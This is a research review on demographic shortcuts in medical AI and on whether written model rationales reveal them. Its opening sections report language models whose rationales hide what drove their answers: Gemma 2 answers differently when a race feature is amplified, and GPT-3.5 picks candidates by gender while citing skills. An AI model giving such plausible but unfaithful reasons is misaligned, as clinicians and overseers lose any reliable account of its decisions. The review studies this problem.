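# Can written model rationales reveal demographic shortcuts in medical prediction?

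## What is a demographic shortcut, and what would it take for a rationale to reveal one?

Medical prediction models use an image, a record or a written note to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, or what should happen to the patient next. They learn from patterns in past cases, and some of those patterns reflect patients' demographics rather than their illness. A demographic shortcut is a prediction rule that uses race, sex, age or a stand-in for one of them because it tracks the diagnosis in the data, not because it bears on the individual patient's disease. Language models now also answer medical questions and give written reasons for their answers. A clinician may well use those reasons to check what drove the answer.

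*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) gives an example in which that check fails. Ahsan and Wallace showed Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, the summary of a patient's hospital stay and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The prompt required a line naming the patient's race, then a yes or no, then the reasoning. The model wrote that the note did not mention race, answered no, and explained that nothing in the note suggested such a risk. Ahsan and Wallace then ran the same note again while amplifying one of the model's internal features, which activates on words such as "African American". This time the model gave the patient's race as African American, answered yes, and cited the patient's stress and anxiety and a medication for a mental health condition as its reasons.

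In effect, the model gave opposite answers for two patients with identical findings, and both rationales cited only those findings. The feature also responds to words such as "incarceration" and "cocaine", so the intervention may have changed more than race, but the rationales don't mention whatever it changed.

### Encoding, reliance and the written reason

*ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, defines shortcut learning as the use of non-causal correlations that predict well in the training data but become unstable when the data change. These correlations need not involve demographics. A site shortcut, for example, relies on the hospital, scanner or department. The scanner model can strongly predict which images carry a hip fracture label, presumably because different patients end up on different machines. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025)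 gives two other examples, chest drains and surgical skin markings, which are traces of what doctors had already done. Unlike a chest drain, the cues to race or sex in a medical image may be invisible to human experts.

A model can hold information about a patient's sex without using it. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, say that a model encodes an attribute when someone can infer the attribute from its internal features with better than chance accuracy. This is a weak condition, which any accurate breast cancer classifier meets because it returns positive results for women far more often than for men and its internal features must differ accordingly. Reliance is a stronger condition, which holds when the prediction would change if someone changed or removed the information about the attribute.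 Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, warn against inferring reliance from encoding.

With text, the most direct evidence that a model relies on an attribute comes from a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for that attribute. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never cited gender. One favored the younger woman for her problem-solving skills, and another favored the older woman for her age and experience. A detailed enough description provides an acceptable reason for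 either choice.

The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the answer changes. It means little by itself, because a language model may also change its answer when the same input is run again. The share of answers that change on such reruns is the noise floor, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares its flips with this floor. The floor can be high. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models five times each on 352 emergency cases. One model gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, and they dropped it from the audit.

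The two versions of a question must also differ only in the patient's demographics. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) put short demographic descriptions in front of medical exam questions, and 20.3% of answers changed. In one question, the added text introduced a 45-year-old white male, but the original text described a 25-year-old woman. If the answer changes there, the contradiction may be the reason rather than race. The paper calls the exercise a stress test.

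A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer. If the model writes it before answering, it is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Only a rationale written before the answer can have influenced it, but one written afterwards can still correctly describe what did. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls influencing the answer "causal" faithfulness and correctly describing what influenced it "explanatory" faithfulness. A clinician looking for a shortcut needs the rationale to have explanatory faithfulness.

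A rationale is faithful if it reports what drove the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They also argue that human judgment cannot test faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. By that argument, a clinician who finds a rationale medically sensible has learned only that it is plausible. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than demand perfection.

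### Which systems write reasons at all

Much of the evidence on demographic shortcuts comes from systems that give no written reasons for their predictions. An image classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a number, such as the probability of fluid around the lungs. A risk score does the same with a patient's records. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the best-known failure of a risk score, which Aljohani and colleagues summarize. A widely used program for selecting patients for extra care used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Past spending on Black patients had been lower, so the program assigned them lower risk than equally ill white patients.

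The question of whether rationales reveal shortcuts therefore applies directly only to language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. The classifiers still matter because they show what information about patients medical images contain, and vision-language models receive the same images. A developer can also attach a text generator to a classifier to add a written explanation to its numerical output, an arrangement Jacovi and Goldberg discuss. A generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible text, but that text is not guaranteed to describe the classifier.

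Language models are easier to test than image models in one respect, because a tester can change a patient's sex in a clinical note by editing a few words. To do the same to a chest X-ray, the tester would have to alter the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue and the size of the organs, and Petersen and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in general which of those differences a disease model should ignore.

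### When age, sex or ancestry is sound medicine

Disease rates differ between groups. Brown and colleagues give the examples of breast cancer, which is more common in women, melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin, and keloid scarring, which is more common in people with darker skin. A model that did not account for these differences could perform worse. If a breast cancer classifier had to return positive results at the same rate for men and women, it would have to misclassify some of them.

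When the same demographic facts replace clinical evidence, they harm atypical patients, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately made a language model pick rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient is a woman. The disease is more common in women, but the rule is a shortcut because the model uses it in place of the clinical evidence.

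Researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues define it as an effect of the attribute that does not considerably improve performance but does affect fairness, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means. Sharma's definition in *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) is stricter. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a model that treats older-looking retinas as glaucomatous will score well wherever the sick patients are older than the healthy ones. Sharma still calls this a shortcut because the model would flag healthy older people. Aging and glaucoma also both change the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and Sharma accepts that overlap in the image itself as biology rather than a shortcut.

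The stricter view seems better for a clinician who already knows the patient's age. If the image score already reflects age, a clinician who then adjusts for age counts it twice.

Race needs more care than age. Brown and colleagues treat it as a social construct whose link to the diagnosis in their X-ray data resembles a spurious correlation. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a model could ideally pick up only the physiological differences that matter for a task, which the usual categories of race and ethnicity capture crudely.

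Whether using a demographic attribute counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Uterine fibroids are more prevalent among Black women, and an estimate of risk across a population can reasonably reflect that. But Ahsan and Wallace asked their models to find evidence of fibroids in one patient's own history, and prevalence is irrelevant to that task. In triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, Aljohani and colleagues hold that race, language, insurance and housing should not alter the urgency of an otherwise identical case unless they change its clinical severity. A recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance warning should sometimes alter the urgency.

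Test designers can decide beforehand whether a patient's demographics should affect the answer. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote cases in which the first diagnostic steps should be the same for both sexes given the same findings, so a systematic difference between the sexes counts against the model. In ordinary exam questions, the correct answer may depend on demographics, so Purkayastha and colleagues are right not to treat every changed answer as unfair.

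A rationale is therefore not faulty just because it cites race. If race influenced the answer, the clinician needs to know so they can judge whether the influence was sound.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 clinical cases through a model twice, once with a white patient and once with a Black patient. The answer changes in 60 of the counterfactual pairs. To keep the example simple, the noise floor is zero, so race accounts for all 60 flips. The auditor then reads the rationale for the Black patient in each pair and notes whether it cites race as a reason. The counts here and below are invented.

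| | Rationale cites race | Rationale does not cite race | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race changed the answer | 6 (influence revealed) | 54 (influence hidden) | 60 |
| Race did not change the answer | 94 (false alarm) | 846 (rightly left out) | 940 |
| All pairs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The mention rate is the share of changed answers whose rationale cites the factor that changed them. Here it is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Race changed the answer in 6 of the 100 pairs whose rationale cites race, and in 54 of the 900 pairs whose rationale does not. Both rates are 6%, so knowing whether a rationale cites race does not help a reader predict whether race changed the answer.

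Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, offer a way to score such a table. They treat the rationale as a classifier of which factors mattered. Its true positive rate is the mention rate, 10% here, and its false positive rate is 94 out of 940, also 10%. Their summary measure is the phi coefficient, the correlation between "race changed the answer" and "the rationale cites race". If the four inner cells, read left to right and top to bottom, are a, b, c and d, the numerator of phi is ad − bc. Here that is 6 × 846 − 54 × 94 = 0, so the correlation is zero.

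Other scores make the same rationales look better. The citation matches the facts in 852 of the 1,000 pairs, mostly because race rarely came up. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a score that counts only hidden influences as failures, as a share of all examples. It would give these rationales 94.6%, but the paper cautions that the score approaches its maximum when flips are rare.

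The mention rate alone is also not enough, because a model can reach 100% by citing everything. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model that repeats its whole input as its explanation would pass any test that looks only for omissions. *Counterfactual Tests* removed single objects from everyday photographs and found that the reasoning traces of vision-language models sometimes omitted an object whose removal had greatly shifted the answer, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had barely mattered.

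The table's rows and columns depend on what counts as a flip and what counts as a citation. An answer whose probability moves from 49% to 51% may count as a flip while one that moves from 1% to 49% does not, although the second shift is far larger. A rationale that opens with "a 54-year-old Black woman with chest pain" mentions race without giving it as a reason, and so does the line about race that Ahsan and Wallace's prompt required. A simple word search would count both as citations.

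An auditor with both runs can fill in the whole table. A clinician has one patient, one answer and one rationale, and so can see whether the rationale cites race but not whether race changed the answer. For that to be informative, the rationale must cite race when race mattered and leave it out when it did not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rationales cited race in 48 of the 60 flips and in only 47 of the 940 unchanged pairs. A citation would then raise the chance that race had changed the answer from 6% to about 51%, and its absence would lower that chance to about 1%. Even with these much better rationales, almost half of the citations would be false alarms, because flips are so rare.

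## Can a model tell a patient's race, sex or hospital from images and notes?

A model can take a demographic shortcut only if its input contains some information about the patient's demographics. A clinical note often states age, sex and race, but a chest X-ray does not. Radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested that belief in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, mainly on about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University. They treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and white patients because the other groups were too small or inconsistently recorded.

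The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The lower end of that range includes external validation, in which a network trained on one collection is tested on images from another. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks did not do badly on images from other hospitals, which suggests they had learned more than one hospital's habits.

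The networks might still have been recognizing something else that differs between the groups, such as body size or illness. Gichoya and colleagues therefore checked how well each of these predicted race by itself. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. The networks also did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal finding. A more worrying result is that the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of disease. That is still well above chance, but the drop was much larger than in the other controls, and the paper's main text does not discuss it.

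### A signal with no location

Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find which parts of the signal revealed race. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and discards fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks could still predict race after a good deal of either kind of filtering. They predicted it well even after high-pass filtering so strong that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and some signal remained even at 4 by 4.

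Cropping did not isolate the signal either. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blanking out any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square gave almost the same performance as the whole image. They also made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so those areas contained only part of the signal.

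A person can point to a cue only if removing some part of the image changes the prediction. Here, almost any region is enough to make the prediction, and no single region is necessary because the others carry much the same information. The cue is also harder to name than a chest drain, because radiologists have no term for a faint pattern that runs through lung and other tissue at every level of detail. A vision-language model learns its medical vocabulary largely from clinicians' writing, so it would presumably lack a term too, even if the pattern influenced its answer.

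### Why heart ultrasound gives a different answer

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got a different result with echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. For sex, the AUC was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Age estimates were off by about seven years at Stanford and nine at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUC was only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart did worse, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60.

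Duffy and colleagues then showed that a network can seem to recognize race when it is recognizing sex or age. They built a series of training sets that tied race to sex more and more tightly, from one in which men made up half of the white patients and half of the rest to one in which every white patient was a man and every other patient was a woman. As the imbalance grew, the network's AUC for race rose from little better than chance toward 0.84, its AUC for sex. Tying race to age had the same effect. The network predicted sex and age about equally well however tightly the researchers tied them to race.

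Real records contain weaker links of this kind. At Cedars-Sinai, 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of white patients' records listed chronic kidney disease. Diagnoses alone, without any video, separated white patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai networks did.

Both teams compared images with known confounders but got different results. In the echocardiogram study, diagnoses predict race about as well as the videos do, so the videos may contain no further information about race. In the X-ray study, the confounders predict race much less accurately than the images do, so the X-rays must contain other information about it. The type of image is a likely reason for the difference, since a chest X-ray shows bone and soft tissue across the whole chest, whereas standard measurements of the heart vary little by race. But Gichoya and colleagues could rule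 out only the confounders they had measured, and body-mass index describes a body in much less detail than an X-ray does. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had found that networks predicted race from X-rays only moderately well, and attributed even that to other correlations in the data. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method used in that study may have limited the networks' accuracy.

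A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will or won't recognize race in a given kind of image. A high AUC also doesn't show what the model is recognizing. If a model infers race from kidney disease, heart failure and age, a rationale that cites them will read like ordinary medical reasoning.

### Hospitals, scanners and stains

An image can reveal its hospital even more clearly than the patient's race. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which of three hospital systems had taken a chest X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai in New York, and for 96% of those from Indiana. Another network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai images as inpatient or emergency department without error. The two departments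 used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with their colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards.

Knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, partly because the team's labeling software was more likely to mark Mount Sinai's reports as positive. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled patients, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help.

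Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana, which had supplied no training images. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the network came to rely on which hospital an image came from, so the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

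One of the model's cues was an easily visible metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the model could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average.

A site shortcut can also arise inside one health system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their networks identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. The researchers then compared the fracture patients with increasingly similar patients. Matching on age and sex barely changed the fracture AUC, at 0.76, so an audit that controlled only for those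 two variables would have missed the shortcut. Matching also on body-mass index, pain and recent falls lowered the AUC to 0.67. When they added scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, no better than guessing.

Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 throughout, which suggests that models do not always rely on available shortcuts. Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match on here. But the model had also been trained on twice as many X-rays, and it first cropped each one to the hip joint, which removes the corners where scanners and technicians leave marks.

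The same paper simulates a clinician who treats the image score as independent of what they already know about the patient and combines the two. This gave an AUC of 0.84, better than the 0.79 from patient data alone. A model trained on both together, which can allow for the overlap between them, reached 0.86, a small difference that the clinician would have no way of noticing.

A network that recognizes which hospital a pathology slide came from can seem to recognize the patient's ancestry. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied six cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumor samples from many hospitals. Networks identified the source hospital with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Differences in staining were one cause, but the AUC still averaged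 over 0.85 after the standard color corrections.

The networks also predicted the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients, with an AUC of 0.798, when slides from the same hospital appeared in both the training and the test data. When Howard and colleagues put each hospital's slides in only one of the two sets, the AUC fell to 0.507. The networks had apparently been recognizing hospitals, whose patients differ in ancestry. For colorectal cancer the AUC fell only from 0.883 to 0.795, so part of that signal may come from the tissue or from something else that hospitals share.

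A network can encode which hospital a slide came from without being trained to recognize hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures revealed the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from the network trained to classify cancer types on slides from this collection.

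### Insurance type in a normal X-ray

Images may also contain information about income. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to tell patients with private insurance from patients with public insurance, a common stand-in for low income in the United States. They used only X-rays with no abnormal finding, and only patients under 65, since most older Americans have public insurance whatever their income. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, which fell to 0.50 with random labels. Age, race and sex together gave an AUC of at most 0.59. The signal was diffuse, like the signal for race, and removing any ninth of the image hardly affected performance.

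The cause is unclear. Chen and colleagues consider whether poverty affects the body through nutrition, stress and illness, or whether the networks recognize equipment and sites. They favor the first explanation, partly because the result was strongest on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital. This argument is weak because Zech and Badgeley found that department and scanner could be identified almost perfectly within one hospital system, and because the MIMIC-CXR training set was nearly six times as large as the other. Age could also play a part. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* had reported the same AUC of 0.70 for insurance and suggested that age might explain it, because its network focused on joints and the edges of bones. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding patients over 65, but they sorted the rest into only three age bands, which may understate age's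 contribution.

### Notes with race removed

Models can infer a patient's race from clinical notes even after the words that state it are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from more than four million nursing notes from hospitals in Boston and New York. They then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. The best reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

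Some of the remaining clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. Words for bruising, redness and paleness pointed to white patients. Nurses should record these signs in everyone but may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. When the researchers also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each group, the AUC was still 0.73.

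Adam and colleagues then showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers had picked a hard sample, with four notes that a model had classified correctly, four it had misclassified and two on which it was unsure. The survey therefore does not show that models beat physicians on the same notes, but it does suggest that physicians cannot be relied on to spot these clues. Their confidence was not a reliable guide either, since answers given with "some idea" of the patient's race were right only 40% of the time.

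Adam and colleagues point out that even a perfect method for highlighting the influential words would not help physicians, because a physician who saw "bruising" highlighted could not judge whether the model was using it as a proxy for race. A written rationale that cited the bruising would not help them judge this either.

To test whether such clues could do harm, the researchers attached an invented treatment decision to real notes. Equal shares of Black and white patients had a condition that called for treatment, but white patients received it more often. A model trained on the notes with statements of race removed still reproduced about a third of the disparity, so a gap of 30 percentage points in treatment became a gap of nearly 10 in its recommendations. The model was a simple one based on word counts. Language models, some of which have internal features that respond to race, may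 pick up subtler clues.

### What encoding does not prove

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reusable for many tasks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether three of these models encode patient demographics. Without changing the networks, they trained linear probes, simple models that predict an attribute from a weighted sum of a network's internal features. The table gives the probes' AUCs on chest X-rays from CheXpert.

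| Foundation model | Training data | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Race scores are lower here than in the work of Gichoya and colleagues, probably because they trained whole networks to predict race, while these probes used features learned for other purposes. A simple probe can also miss information that a more flexible one finds. After Askari and Golnari erased the demographic information that a linear probe can use, a more flexible probe still recovered sex from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.994. A low score from a simple probe is therefore poor evidence that a network does not encode an attribute.

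A high score at predicting an attribute does not show that a model's diagnoses depend on it. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. But they also say that their work established no new disparities, and their main experiments trained networks to predict race rather than disease. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of their study, includes a more relevant experiment, which tested whether networks trained to detect disease could also predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) discusses that experiment and calls for more work on whether such information contributes to gaps in accuracy between groups.

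A model may not rely on a hospital's signature even when its pathology slides contain one. Howard and colleagues tested several predictions, all using slides from which a network could identify the hospital. When no hospital's slides appeared in both the training and test sets, models could no longer predict ancestry in breast cancer, so that prediction had depended on the hospital's signature. They predicted HER2 status, a marker that guides breast cancer treatment, and tumor grade in head and neck cancer as well as before.

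Sharma similarly found in retinal images that how much a layer encoded about age did not predict whether the diagnosis relied on that information. In one foundation model, a linear probe could estimate age about equally well from early, middle and late layers, while in another the information had disappeared by the final stage.

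## How do researchers show that a prediction uses this information?

Researchers can't edit a patient's age in an X-ray as cleanly as in a written note, so they have had to look for less direct evidence that an image model relies on age. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses the characteristics it encodes.

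### Sick patients labeled healthy

If a model treats group membership as evidence of health or illness, it should make different mistakes in different groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues looked for such differences in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection, separately and combined. They focused on underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient "No Finding". They considered this potentially worse than naming the wrong disease, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a clinician who may correct the error.

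On MIMIC-CXR, the networks more often underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often underdiagnosed even more. The same groups tended to have fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which a model labels a healthy patient sick, so the networks leaned toward "healthy" for these patients. Harder-to-read X-rays alone would not explain this pattern, because they should have made both kinds of error more common.

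A shortcut would produce that pattern, but so could milder disease in younger patients, if they have it, because milder disease is easier to miss. The labels may also be less accurate for some groups. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked how well it worked in different groups of patients. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, so the records may contain the same bias. The NIH data showed a different pattern, with men and patients over 80 the most underdiagnosed, although the figure for patients over 80 is based on only 37 X-rays.

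Similar gaps appear in a model trained without disease labels, so biased labels cannot be the whole explanation. CheXzero, a vision-language foundation model, learned from X-rays and their reports. It scores how well an image fits a written description and does not give reasons. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups.

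The same team tested CheXzero on 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection. Miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the findings. Miss rates for patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of them. The age gap was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, but only 163 X-rays showed these tubes, and perhaps very few of those came from young adults.

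CheXzero also encodes demographics. A linear probe of its features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94, while the radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that a foundation model's features differed more between the sexes and between racial groups than did those of a network trained on CheXpert. Encoding might explain the gaps in error rates, but finding both in one model does not show that the encoding causes the gaps.

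### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Researchers can train many models and test whether those that encode more demographic information are also less fair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with various settings and debiasing methods. Each network predicted one of four labels: "No Finding", fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They measured how much demographic information a network encoded by the AUC of a linear probe that predicted race, sex or age group from the network's last layer of features.

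The researchers then compared how often each network missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100. The gap between those age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

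Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations make that likely but don't prove it, because the networks were trained with different settings. A setting that makes a network encode more information about age could also widen the gap in some other way.

The debiasing methods worked well on patients from the same hospital. One of them, adversarial training, penalizes a network when a second network can identify the patient's group from the first network's features. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. Adversarial training and another method closed this gap with little loss of accuracy.

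The benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues ran the networks on five more collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The networks that were most accurate on their original data were also the most accurate on the new collections, but this was not true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One network trained on CheXpert mislabeled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a developer's tests to show that a model will be fair for its own patients.

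### Varying the encoding on purpose

Brown and colleagues varied how much information about age a network encodes, using a method called shortcut testing, or ShorT. They gave the network two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, that share internal features. During training, errors in the age output adjust the shared features, and the researchers multiply that adjustment by a number they choose. A positive number makes the features carry more information about age, a negative number removes that information, and zero leaves an ordinary effusion model. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings.

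The researchers measured how much information about age a model's features contained by testing how accurately a linear probe could estimate age from them. Guessing the average age for everyone gave a mean error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years. Using the features of the ordinary effusion model, the probe had an error of 11.9 years, so those features contained some information about age, but not much.

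Brown and colleagues measure unfairness by separation, which is how steeply a network's true and false positive rates change with the patient's age. If separation is s, performance changes over Δa years by a factor of roughly e^(s·Δa), so a separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age. They conclude that the networks are taking a shortcut if unfairness rises and falls with the encoding of age across the 125 networks.

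To check the method, the researchers strengthened or weakened the link between age and effusion in the training data. A shortcut gives a negative correlation in the table below, because a larger error in estimating age means the model encodes less information about age.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
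| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.116 (not significant) |

The clearest result comes from networks that encoded age equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Their performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when they were trained on balanced data, and by 47% when they were trained on biased data. Networks can therefore contain the same amount of information about age but differ greatly in how much they use it.

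This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.82 that Yang and colleagues found. All their networks were trained on one dataset, in which the link between age and diagnosis was fixed, so networks that encoded more information about age had more of a shortcut to use. When the link varies between datasets, the amount of age information a network encodes is a poor guide to how much it uses the shortcut.

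Researchers using ShorT also found a race shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut had not made the original more accurate.

The method found no significant evidence of a shortcut in a skin model that recognizes acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But its unfairness did not change significantly with how strongly it encoded age, so Brown and colleagues looked to other explanations, such as a condition that looks different in different groups, or poorer labels. Still, the correlation for acne was −0.177, close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

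ShorT can show that a shortcut exists but not how large it is. It also requires retraining the model many times, which a hospital that bought a finished product cannot do.

### Erasing age and sex from the features

Sharma proposed a test that leaves the foundation model as it is. If removing the information about age makes a model worse, the cause could be a shortcut or a real overlap between the signs of aging and the signs of disease, and the test aims to tell which. It has four steps:

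1. Erase age and sex. A foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. The average point for patients aged 60 or over, minus the average for younger patients, gives an age direction. The difference between the sexes gives a sex direction. The tester removes from every image's features whatever lies along these two directions.
2. Measure the loss. The tester trains a simple disease classifier on the features before and after erasure, and compares the AUCs.
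3. Match the patients. The tester pairs each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, drops everyone else, and repeats the first two steps. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in this group, so a loss that came from a shortcut should disappear, while a loss that came from an overlap should remain.
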